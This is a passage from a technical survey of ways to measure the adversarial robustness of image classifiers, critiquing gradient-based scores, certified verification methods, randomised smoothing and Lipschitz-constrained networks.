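On ImageNet, skewness ranks the four networks in the same order as the attack does, but it fails across datasets. The CIFAR-10 DenseNet has a much higher skewness than VGG-19 on ImageNet, which should make it more fragile, yet it misclassifies 28% of the images and VGG-19 misclassifies 87%. This may be because the team measured the slopes after a first step at the smallest noise level, and the formula needs an image that the network still classifies correctly at that point. The skewness of VGG-19 then describes only the 13% of photos that it still classified correctly after the first step.

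Skewness isn't comparable across attacks either. On CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 misclassified 58% of images under the raw-gradient attack and 50% under the sign attack, but its skewness was higher for the sign attack (3.66 compared with 3.28).

Agarwal's team considered prediction the main advantage of skewness. Skewness measured at the smallest noise level sometimes indicated which of two networks would do worse at a larger one, even when the error rates at the smallest level suggested the opposite. Their results contain four such reversals, all between ResNet-18 and VGG-13, but only the raw-gradient result on CIFAR-10 is a real prediction. The other three come from mistakes on unaltered images, which count toward the error rates but not the skewness. On CIFAR-100, for example, VGG-13 misclassifies 29.2% of images before any attack and ResNet-18 misclassifies 21.2%. Without these mistakes, ResNet-18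 already has more errors than VGG-13 at the smallest noise level.

The validation used only one-step attacks, and the score measures the slope in the direction those attacks take. Images with low scores were misclassified first, which confirms that the networks are roughly linear over changes this small. This is weak evidence about attacks that correct their direction as they go. The team acknowledged that the score becomes less accurate as the noise grows, and left direction-correcting attacks to future work.

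### The same ratio for attacks with several steps

That work, *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), shares an author with the earlier paper. Its Adversarial Converging Time Score (ACTS) uses the same ratio. For an attack with several steps, ACTS averages the closing speed over all the directions the attack took. It includes only the ten most probable rivals. Raising the number to 50 made little difference to the results, which is encouraging for networks with a thousand classes, at least for small changes.

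The team tested ACTS on ImageNet with Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They used the one-step sign attack, its iterative version, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the budget and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. The two iterative attacks took only three steps. The ℓ∞ budgets ran from 0.1/255 to 0.3/255, so even the largest was less than a tenth of the usual budget.

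The comparison of ACTS with CLEVER used two histograms of scores, one for images that an attack fooled and one for images that survived, and measured how much of the total area they shared. A perfect score would give no overlap. On 1,000 photos, the overlap was between 0.9% and 10.9% for ACTS, and between 7.5% and 19.1% for CLEVER. However, even a score unrelated to the attack gives a small overlap when the attack fools few images. At the smallest budget, the sign attack fooled about 21% of the photos that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, so an unrelated score would overlap by about 21%. By that standard, the 1.6% overlap for ACTS in that test is a strong result, while CLEVER's 14% is weak. ACTS was also over 2,000 times faster than CLEVER, taking 0.04 to 0.13 seconds per image.

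The comparison is unequal, though, because ACTS uses the direction of the attack that later tests it, while CLEVER estimates a bound for every possible attack. To compute ACTS for a multi-step attack, an evaluator also has to run the attack first, which already shows whether it succeeds.

ACTS does much worse at ranking networks than at ranking photos. Its average score was 4.46 for VGG-16, 3.05 for Inception-v3 and 2.56 for ResNet-50. CLEVER gave the same order, and the paper concluded that VGG-16 was the most robust of the three. But in the paper's attack results, VGG-16 had the lowest accuracy under every attack at every budget. Under the one-step attack at 0.3/255, it kept 39% of the photos it had classified correctly, compared with 46% for ResNet-50 and 56% for Inception-v3. The mismatch probably comes from averaging the scores. A minority of photos with very high scores can raise a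 network's mean, while an attack with a tiny budget only succeeds on the photos with the lowest scores.

### Distances between classes

ROBY uses no gradients at all. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, worked with a network's features, the numbers that it passes to its final layer. For each class k, they averaged the features of the test images to get a centre c_k, and then took the average distance r_k from the images to that centre. The score for two classes is

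$$\text{ROBY}_{k,l}=r_k+r_l-\|c_k-c_l\| ,$$

and the network's score is the normalised average over all pairs of classes. A low score means compact classes that lie far apart, which should leave more room for changes before an image crosses into another class. (One of the paper's equations replaces r_k with one minus a normalised distance, which would make compact classes look worse. The published algorithm uses the form given here.)

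The team trained ten architectures on each of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes). The correlation between ROBY and the success rate of PGD ranged from 0.89 to 0.98. Computing the score took about 0.2 seconds per network, compared with 16 to 31 seconds for the attack. None of the tests used ImageNet.

The paper lists two attack success rates and six feature scores for each network, and on each dataset, surprisingly, all eight give the same ranking of the ten networks. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ attack succeeded on 55.04% of the images for ResNet-50 and 55.08% for Inception V2, a difference of four images in 10,000, yet every feature score still gives the same order for these two networks. Chance differences between training runs would normally change the order of networks this close, so the result needs independent replication.

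A later test was less favourable. *RDI* (2025) reports that ROBY correlates poorly with attack success, and blames the normalisation, which makes scores hard to compare between networks. This paper also had a rival score to promote, the Robustness Difference Index. If b is the average distance from the class centres to their common mean, and r the average distance from an image to its class centre, the index is

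$$\text{RDI}=\frac{b-r}{\max(b,r)} .$$

The index lies between −1 and 1, and higher values are supposed to mean more robust networks. Because it compares each class with one common centre, its computing time grows slowly with the number of classes. ROBY compares every pair of classes, which requires 45 comparisons for ten classes and 499,500 for a thousand. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the index took a twenty-fifth of ROBY's computing time.

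The index agreed better with attacks on six or seven networks per dataset, but some of those attacks were weak. On CIFAR-10, PGD had a budget of 0.1 but took ten steps of 0.0025, which can move a pixel value by at most 0.025 from where the attack starts, a quarter of the budget.

ROBY largely fails a harder test, measuring the robustness gained through adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training changed ResNet-50's ROBY score only from 0.4138 to 0.4133 and slightly worsened MobileNetV2's. An adversarially trained SqueezeNet scored 0.60, far worse than a standard ResNet-101 at 0.21. Chen and colleagues found larger improvements when they computed the score on adversarial images, but generating those images requires an attack.

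ROBY and the newer index depend only on the features of unaltered test images, so neither can measure how a network behaves on inputs between those images. Both would rate two networks as equally robust if the networks produced identical features for every test image, even if one network's features changed much faster when someone altered a pixel.

### Fisher information

A score from June 2026 returns to gradients. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* uses the matrix

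$$F(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,\nabla\log p_k\,(\nabla\log p_k)^{\top},$$

in which p_k is the predicted probability of class k and the gradients are with respect to the pixels. A small change δ alters the predicted probabilities by about ½ δᵀFδ, measured as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The matrix norm ‖F‖, its largest eigenvalue, therefore indicates how much the most damaging small change of a given length alters the prediction. The paper turns this into two dataset scores: the mean of ‖F‖, which is low for a robust network, and the mean of 1/‖F‖, which is high for one.

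For an ImageNet photo, F has 150,528 rows and columns, or 22.7 billion entries. Nobody needs to compute them, because F is a sum of K terms with one gradient each, so its rank is at most K. With the gradients as the columns of a matrix Q and the probabilities on the diagonal of Λ,

$$F=Q\Lambda Q^{\top}\quad\text{has the same largest eigenvalue as}\quad \Lambda^{1/2}Q^{\top}Q\,\Lambda^{1/2}.$$

The second matrix has only K rows and columns, so one million entries for a thousand classes.

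Even so, computing the score on 500 CIFAR-100 images took 3.2 times as long as running the PGD attack for a ResNet-18, and 1.3 times as long for ViT-B/16, a transformer. The paper also offers a faster estimate from random vectors, but its error grows with the number of classes. On random test matrices, the error was 14% with ten classes and 74% with a thousand. A version that needs only the network's outputs gave values about 230 to 1,060 times smaller than the version that uses gradients, because a random direction in pixel space is almost never close to the most damaging one.

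The paper describes a strong correlation between its score and adversarial vulnerability. However, its reported correlation coefficients, between 0.80 and 0.95, compare the score with another measure of slope, a Lipschitz constant estimated from gradients at the same images, rather than with attack results.

The paper's attacks were often too strong to rank the networks: when every network's accuracy falls to about zero, there is no order for a score to match. The paper used 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, twice the usual budget for ImageNet. The attack succeeded on every photo that the only ImageNet network in the results, a ResNet-18, had classified correctly. It also succeeded on 99% to 100% of images for all four standard networks on Tiny-ImageNet and for three of the four on CIFAR-10.

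A more informative comparison comes from four CIFAR-10 networks that the team had trained on adversarial examples from the C&W attack.

| Network | Mean of ‖F‖ | Mean of 1/‖F‖ | C&W success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.18 | 5.2 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 124.6 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 77.4 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG-16 | 0.09 | 97,686 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

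The mean reciprocal ranks the networks in the same order as C&W, while the mean norm's ranking matches neither attack's. The paper gives its sample size as 500 images, but these success rates are exactly those that 77, 74, 33 and 84 images would give. For ViT-B/16, they equal 13/33 and 32/33. The rates therefore probably come from 100 images per network, of which ViT-B/16 classified only 33 correctly. With so few images, the gap between ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 under C&W could easily be chance, and the mean reciprocal's agreement with C&W depends on that gap.

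The mean reciprocal is also unstable. One image with a norm of 0.00001 adds 200 to an average over 500 images, no matter how fragile the other 499 are. VGG-16 scores 97,686 in this table but 1.04 in another of the paper's CIFAR-10 comparisons, where it ranks lowest of four networks.

### Multiplying the logits by five

Multiplying all of a network's logits by 5 leaves the highest logit highest on every input, so no decision boundary moves. Every minimal distortion and robust accuracy therefore stays the same, and a sound robustness score should too.

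For two classes with margin m, the Fisher norm simplifies to

$$\|F\|=p(1-p)\,\|\nabla m\|_2^2,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} .$$

At a margin of 2, p is 0.881 and p(1−p) is 0.105. Multiplying the logits by 5 raises the margin to 10, which lowers p(1−p) to 0.0000454. It also makes the gradient five times as long, so its squared length grows 25-fold. The norm therefore falls by a factor of about 92 (25 × 0.0000454 / 0.105 ≈ 1/92), and the network appears far more robust at this image.

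At a margin of 0.1, the same multiplication raises the norm about 24-fold. The scaling makes confidently classified images look more robust and uncertain ones less robust, so it can raise or lower a dataset's average and reverse the ranking of two networks. The paper presents this sensitivity to confidence as an advantage over plain gradient measures, arguing that a confident prediction indicates a stable region. But a confident prediction only means that the margin is large, and the nearest misclassified image can still be close.

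The next table applies the test to the other scores, again for two classes and a margin of 2 where the margin matters.

| Score | Effect of multiplying the logits by 5 |
|---|---|
| DeepFool's first step, CLEVER | None |
| Noise Sensitivity Score, ACTS | None for two classes |
| ROBY | Depends on the normalisation and on which layer grows |
| Robustness Difference Index | None |
| GREAT Score | Rises from 0.95 to 1.25 |
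| Fisher information, mean norm | Falls about 92-fold |
| Fisher information, mean reciprocal | Rises about 92-fold |

The scores in the first two rows divide a margin by a slope. Scaling up the logits multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. With more than two classes, the Noise Sensitivity Score and ACTS can still shift a little, because the direction of the attack changes slightly. The attack follows the gradient of the loss, which weights each rival class's gradient by its probability, and larger logits put more of that weight on the closest rival.

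ROBY doesn't change if the factor of 5 enters through the final layer, because it uses features from before that layer. If the features grow fivefold, so do all the distances between them. For two classes with r_k and r_l of 1 and centres 3 apart, the raw score goes from −1 to −5, and the network looks more robust. Rescaling each network's distances by their own range would cancel the factor but also remove real differences between networks. The Robustness Difference Index avoids this problem by dividing one distance by another.

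GREAT Score is proportional to the lead in predicted probability, so it rises whenever the logits grow. Li and colleagues in effect use this dependence to tune the score. They pick a "temperature", a number that divides the logits before the final function turns them into probabilities. But they use the same temperature for all the networks in a ranking, so it can't correct for differences in logit scale between networks.

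*NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025) proposes the neuron cover change rate, which measures how much the outputs of selected neurons change when the input changes, and treats smaller changes as a sign of robustness. Scores of this kind can also change when the network's classifications do not. In a ReLU network, multiplying one neuron's output by 5 and dividing the weights that receive it by 5 leaves the classification of every image the same, but changes in that neuron's output become five times as large. Only a relative measure of change is unaffected.

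Real networks differ in the size of their logits. Defensively distilled networks have extremely large logits, and networks trained for longer or with weaker penalties on large weights also tend to have larger ones.

A score can pass the test without being valid. The Robustness Difference Index passes, although it contains no information about how the network responds to changed pixels.

### What agreement with attacks can show

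Most of these papers validate a score by showing that it ranks networks in the same order as an attack does, and most use very few networks. A random score puts three networks in the right order one time in six, and four networks one time in 24. For five networks, it reaches a rank correlation of at least 0.8 one time in 15. GREAT Score's rank correlation on five ImageNet models was 0.8. A chance match is even more likely when a paper compares several scores with several attacks, as the Fisher information paper does.

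Beating chance also doesn't prove that a score measures robustness. In the ImageNet results of Agarwal and colleagues, ranking the four networks by their error on unaltered photos gives almost the same order as ranking them by the attack, with only ResNet-152 and Inception-v3 swapped. The rank correlation is 0.8, even though error on unaltered photos involves no adversarial changes. A new score should at least beat this correlation, but none of these papers makes the comparison.

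The reference ranking can be unreliable too. Li and colleagues ranked ImageNet models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, on 10,000 random photos at a time. Over 100 trials, the correlation between these rankings and the ranking from all 50,000 photos averaged only 0.907. Rankings from 500 or 100 photos must vary more.

C&W success rates fail the scaling test when the attack's weight λ is fixed. C&W has no distance limit and normally searches for the λ that gives the smallest successful change, but the Fisher information paper fixed λ at 1 and allowed 20 steps. In a linear network with margin m and gradient length g, the attack stops at a distance of λg/2 unless it reaches the boundary first, so it succeeds only if λg² is at least 2m. Multiplying the logits by 5 makes λg² 25 times as large but 2m only five times as large, so the attack succeeds on more images even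 though each image's nearest error is as far away as before.

PGD can mislead in the opposite direction, which is more serious because it can make an unreliable score look reliable. PGD usually follows the gradient of a loss computed from the predicted probabilities, so very large logits can make it fail, as they did with DeepFool on distilled networks. The same large logits lower the Fisher norm of confidently classified images and raise GREAT Score, and they often occur with the widely separated features that improve a network's ROBY score. A network that is not robust could then appear robust under both the score and PGD.

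This may have happened with VGG-16. PGD at 8/255 left 23% of the standard version's correct CIFAR-10 classifications intact, compared with 1% or less for each of the other three standard networks. Among the adversarially trained networks, VGG-16 was again the most resistant to PGD and had by far the lowest Fisher norm. A check that takes little compute would be to divide its logits by a constant, then rerun the attack and recompute the score. If the attack succeeds more often, the earlier agreement came at least partly from the size of the logits.

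## Certified bounds on the minimal distortion

A certificate proves a lower bound on the minimal distortion, which CLEVER only estimates. A radius of zero is a valid bound for every image, so a certified radius is more useful the closer it is to the minimal distortion. How close it comes depends on the method of proof as well as on the network.

### Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants

The cheapest certificate treats the layers one at a time. If one layer stretches the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most L₁, and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch it by at most L₁L₂. For D layers that end in the margin g,

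$$L\le\prod_{i=1}^{D}L_i,\qquad R=\frac{g(x_0)}{\prod_i L_i},$$

and no change shorter than R alters the label. In the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a convolutional or fully connected layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and the constant of a ReLU is 1. The product needs computing only once per network, and each image then costs a single forward pass.

If the Lipschitz bound is 1.5 per layer, the product is about 7.6 for 5 layers and 640 million for 50. A margin of 1.2 then certifies a radius of 0.16 on the shallow network and 2 × 10⁻⁹ on the deep one. A factor of 1.5 is plausible. ResNet-152, for example, has 50 residual blocks, each of which adds its input to the output of its inner layers. The bound for a block is therefore one plus the constant of its inner layers, so an inner constant of only 0.5 gives 1.5.

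The deep network need not be any steeper than the shallow one. Suppose a layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most, throughout the network. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) warn in *LipNeXt* that the bound can be very loose and the certified radius extremely small as a result.

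Analysing the layers jointly with semidefinite programs, which optimise over matrices, gives tighter bounds. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) point out that these programs scale poorly. They break the program into small random pieces during training, and report better Lipschitz bounds on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

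This certificate weakens mainly as the network gets deeper. Image size has less effect, because a convolution's largest singular value depends mostly on its filters and very little on the number of positions where they are applied.

### Complete verification

A complete verifier takes an image and a budget, and either proves that no change within the budget alters the label or produces one that does. Running it with different budgets brackets the minimal distortion. If each run halves the interval, ten runs narrow it from a width of 0.1 to about 0.0001.

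Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced in 2017, did this for ReLU networks. Unlike the linear program of Bastani and colleagues, which fixes every unit in the state it has on the original image, Reluplex lets the states vary. It uses a version of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, that temporarily allows a unit's output to differ from the ReLU of its input. It corrects these errors one at a time, and splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases only when the corrections keep failing.

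Reluplex was tested on the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units and five inputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) recall in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. Two years after Reluplex, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) wrote in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no exact method had handled networks with more than about 100,000 units, and that even networks of that size needed a kind of training that limited what they could learn.

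### Linear bounds and branching

Bound propagation is faster because it computes only a lower bound on the margin. The image is certified as robust if this bound is positive for every rival class, but it may still be robust if any of these bounds is negative.

A network with one input and two units is enough to show why. Let t be the change to the input, with a budget of 0.4, and let the margin be

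$$m(t)=0.25+\max(0,\,t-0.2)-\max(0,\,t),\qquad -0.4\le t\le 0.4 .$$

The margin is lowest when t is at least 0.2, where it equals 0.05, so no change within the budget alters the label. Interval arithmetic, the simplest proof method, bounds each unit separately. The first unit is at least 0 and the second at most 0.4, which gives a lower bound of −0.15 on the margin. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't rule out a change of label. It is too low because it combines values that the two units never take at the same t.

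CROWN, the method behind a family of verifiers, replaces each unit that could be on or off with a straight line:

$$\max(0,t)\le 0.5t+0.2,\qquad \max(0,t-0.2)\ge 0.5\,(t-0.2).$$

Substituting both lines into the margin cancels t and leaves a limit of −0.05, which is closer to the true value but still does not prove robustness. The slope of the lower line can be anything from 0 to 1. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best slope, but in this example 0.5 is already the best.

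Splitting the second unit into its two cases completes the proof. If t is negative, both units are off and the margin is 0.25. If t is positive, the second unit outputs t, and bounding the first unit from below by a line of slope 1 gives a margin of at least 0.25 + (t − 0.2) − t = 0.05. The split raises the lower bound on the margin from −0.15 to 0.05 without changing the network.

In a deep network, CROWN carries the lines back through the layers until the margin has a lower limit that is linear in the pixel values, a·x + b. Within an ℓ∞ budget of ε around the image x₀, the lowest value of this expression is

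$$a\cdot x_0+b-\varepsilon\|a\|_1 .$$

These steps are matrix operations that run quickly on a graphics card. β-CROWN adds the conditions from each split to the same calculation, so the verifier can check many branches at once.

The bounds from this method also get looser with depth, though less than the product of constants does. The lines in each layer depend on the ranges computed for earlier layers, so the looseness accumulates, and wider ranges leave more units undecided and more branches to check. Larger images add units, and the units in deep layers depend on more pixels, each of which can change by up to ε. With a thousand classes, there are also 999 margins to bound.

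### What verifiers handled in 2026

The annual verification competition tests what these methods can now do. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. Teams finalise their tools' settings before they see the final test cases, according to the report on the previous round, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

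The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching and solved 3,164 cases. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five of the test sets.

| Test set | Network | Input values | Weights | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
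| ACAS Xu | 300 units | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNets with 17 and 19 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet with 17 convolutional layers | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifying the aircraft networks once took days. Three tools have now solved all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case, and the winning tool typically took less than three seconds per case.

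The 18 proofs out of 18 for VGG-16 are less impressive than they look, because the cases range from changes to a single randomly chosen pixel to changes to all 150,528 values. They therefore don't give a robust accuracy at any one budget, though they do show that the software can process a full-sized ImageNet network. The middle rows, by contrast, understate what the tools can do on ordinary test images, because the designers of those test sets had removed the images that plain CROWN-style bounds could certify.

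Size isn't the only obstacle to verification. The transformers have about a fiftieth as many weights as the ResNets, and perturbations were limited to 1/255, yet the winning tool left more than a third of the images undecided. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 images, but these are doubtful because it gave ten incorrect answers on two other test sets. A false proof would probably have gone unnoticed here, since the test set's designers had excluded images for which an attack could find an adversarial example.

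The reliability of a certificate depends on the program that produces it. To catch false proofs, one test set contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, lost points on eight of the set's 60 cases, and the overall winner lost points on one.

### Certified and attacked accuracy on the same network

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the chosen budget. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack (*LiST*, 2026). When a complete verifier runs out of time, the images it leaves undecided account for the gap between these two accuracies.

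Ladner and colleagues report this gap for six convolutional networks trained to be both robust and easy to certify. The winner's software had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. The table's fourth column adds the undecided images to the certified ones. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset, ℓ∞ budget, network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Accuracy counting undecided images as robust | Gap |
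|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, normal width | 83.5 | 66.0 | 72.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 74.6 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, normal width | 57.2 | 35.5 | 36.8 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.7 | 34.6 | 35.9 | 1.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255, normal width | 41.2 | 27.8 | 30.2 | 2.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.9 | 28.4 | 32.4 | 4.0 |

In the first two rows, the normal network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's, but the wide network is two points ahead if undecided images are counted as robust. The true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the normal network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one, so either could be more robust. The wide network's range may be larger because it has more units to split, so a ranking by certified accuracy alone could reflect how hard the networks are to analyse rather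 than how robust they are.

The gaps at 8/255 are small, but the training that makes them small also lowers accuracy, and these networks classify only 57% of unaltered photos correctly. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's list, which has no certificate, keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack at the same budget. Its true robust accuracy could be lower, but it would have to be less than half that figure to match the certified networks.

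Another of the competition's test sets shows even more directly that a certificate can depend on how the network is written. The program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided units. The minimal distortions stay the same, but proofs become harder to find. The two leading tools solved all 120 original and rewritten cases, but a baseline tool that uses linear bounds without branching proved only 28 of the 96 properties that hold.

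### Randomised smoothing

All these methods reason about a network's layers, so they have more to do as the layers multiply. Randomised smoothing ignores the layers. Cohen and colleagues take any classifier f and build a new one, g, which returns the label that f gives most often to copies of the image with random Gaussian noise:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr[f(x+\eta)=c],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

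Suppose that f gives the top label to the noisy copies with a probability of at least p_A, and any other label with a probability of at most p_B. Then g keeps its label under every change with an ℓ2 length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.9 becomes 1.28.

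The proof bounds how much the top label's probability can drop when the image moves by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with the image, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if δ is short compared with σ. Among classifiers with the same p_A, the probability drops most for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, Φ⁻¹ of the probability falls by exactly ‖δ‖/σ. With two classes, the label therefore stays the same as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen's team also proved that no method that uses only the two probabilities can certify a larger radius.

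Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates them:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many receive that label.
3. Compute a lower limit on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, assign all the remaining probability to a single rival, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise, abstain.

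If the noise level is 0.5 and about 90,300 of the 100,000 noisy copies of a photo are classified as "wolf", the lower limit on p_A is 0.9. The rival class's probability is therefore at most 0.1, and the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

This guarantee is weak in the ℓ∞ norm. Since √d is 388 for an ImageNet photo, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers every ℓ∞ change only up to 0.64/388, or about 0.4/255, which is a tenth of the usual budget of 4/255. Covering the full budget would take an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. At a noise level of 1, this would require about 12 billion noisy copies per photo even if the classifier labeled every copy correctly, which would take about five months at the speed of the original experiment. Stronger noise reduces the number of copies needed but destroys more of the picture.

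The original ImageNet experiment used ResNet-50 as f and trained it on noisy photos. The table gives the percentage of 500 test photos that g classified correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

| Noise level σ | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

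The sudden zeros come from the sampling. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit on p_A is only 0.99993, which caps the certified radius at 3.8σ. At a noise level of 0.5 the cap is 1.9, so no photo can be certified at a radius of 2.0, however robust g is on it. More noise raises the cap but lowers the accuracy.

Depth affects only the time each copy takes. At 110 seconds per photo, the 500 photos took about 15 hours on one graphics card, and all 50,000 validation photos would take about two months.

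Cohen's team showed that doubling a photo's width and height can double its certified radius. A classifier for the larger photo can average each 2 × 2 block of pixels and pass the result to the smaller photo's classifier. The averaging halves the noise, so the larger photo can take twice the noise level. But √d also doubles, so the ℓ∞ guarantee stays the same.

### The classifier that smoothing certifies

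The certified radius is a lower bound on the minimal distortion of g, not of f. Suppose that the input is a single number, that the noise level is 1, and that f returns "husky" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "wolf" everywhere else. At an input of 0, f returns "husky", but 54% of the noisy copies fall outside the interval, so g returns "wolf" with a certified radius of 0.1.

That radius is also far too small. Moving the input away from 0 in either direction only puts more copies in the "wolf" region, so g returns "wolf" everywhere and the true radius is infinite. The example follows a construction by Cohen's team, who proved that the certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero even when the true radius is infinite. Their formula gives the largest radius that can be certified from the probabilities alone, but a particular g can be much more robust than that.

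A smoothed radius and a DeepFool distance for the same ResNet-50 therefore aren't lower and upper bounds on the same minimal distortion. Getting the certified robustness requires using g, which means classifying many noisy copies of the input for every prediction. With 100 copies, this took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photo, and g abstained on 12% of the photos.

The guarantee is also statistical. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 500 photos yield at most 0.5 wrong certificates on average. This concern is small compared with the others, and more samples or a stricter confidence level can reduce it further.

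Training f on noisy photos lowers accuracy, so later work puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, and a large pretrained classifier that is 88.6% accurate on ImageNet. The paper tests noise levels from 1.0 to 2.0 on 250 photos. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the diffusion model misestimates the added noise, so its output differs from the images the classifier was trained on. Training the classifier to withstand this mismatch gave the best certified ℓ2 accuracy reported so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These certificates cover the denoiser, the classifier and the vote together, so part of any improvement may come from a better denoiser.

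### Networks built to have small Lipschitz constants

The product of layer constants is too large to be useful for ordinary deep networks because its factors exceed 1. If every layer has a constant of 1, the product is also 1 at any depth. Orthogonal matrices have a constant of 1 because they rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. If the whole network has a constant of 1, the difference between two logits can change by at most √2 per unit of ℓ2 distance. A margin of 1.2 then certifies a radius of 1.2/√2, or 0.85, compared with 0.000000002 for the 50-layer network above.

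These certificates hold with certainty and need one forward pass instead of 100,000. Like CLEVER, they divide a margin by a slope, so they also pass the logit-scaling test.

The restriction makes networks hard to train. According to Hu and colleagues, most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million weights, underfitted even CIFAR-100, and did much worse on ImageNet. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training also took a lot of computation. Their LipNeXt updates the weights along the set of orthogonal matrices and, once per pass through the training data, corrects the small errors that have built up.

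They also gave up convolution. They proved that a filter applied to a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes information between neighbouring positions by shifting some of its features sideways, up or down, and it learns the orthogonal matrices rather than the shifts.

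With one to two billion weights, LipNeXt improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Its accuracy was still rising with model size, whereas earlier designs had soon stopped improving. By the same conversion as before, a radius of 1 covers every ℓ∞ change up to about 0.66/255, a sixth of the usual budget. The method can't certify an already trained ResNet-152, because its guarantee comes from replacing the convolutional layers.

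## Robust accuracy under a fixed set of attacks

Few large networks have a useful certificate at the usual ℓ∞ budgets, so researchers mostly measure their robustness by attacking them. Early studies averaged the distance to the nearest error an attack could find, while later ones usually report robust accuracy at one budget. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues encouraged this shift. It trains against the worst perturbation within a fixed budget, so the obvious test is to run the same search on test images. Testing at a fixed budget also takes less computation, because the attack can stop at any error within the limit instead of looking for the nearest one.

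### Projected gradient descent

Mądry's team used projected gradient descent (PGD) for both training and testing. For an ℓ∞ budget, each step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big),$$

where L is the loss, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves every pixel value back within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1. (The attack climbs the loss. It "descends" only in the sense of minimising the negative loss.)

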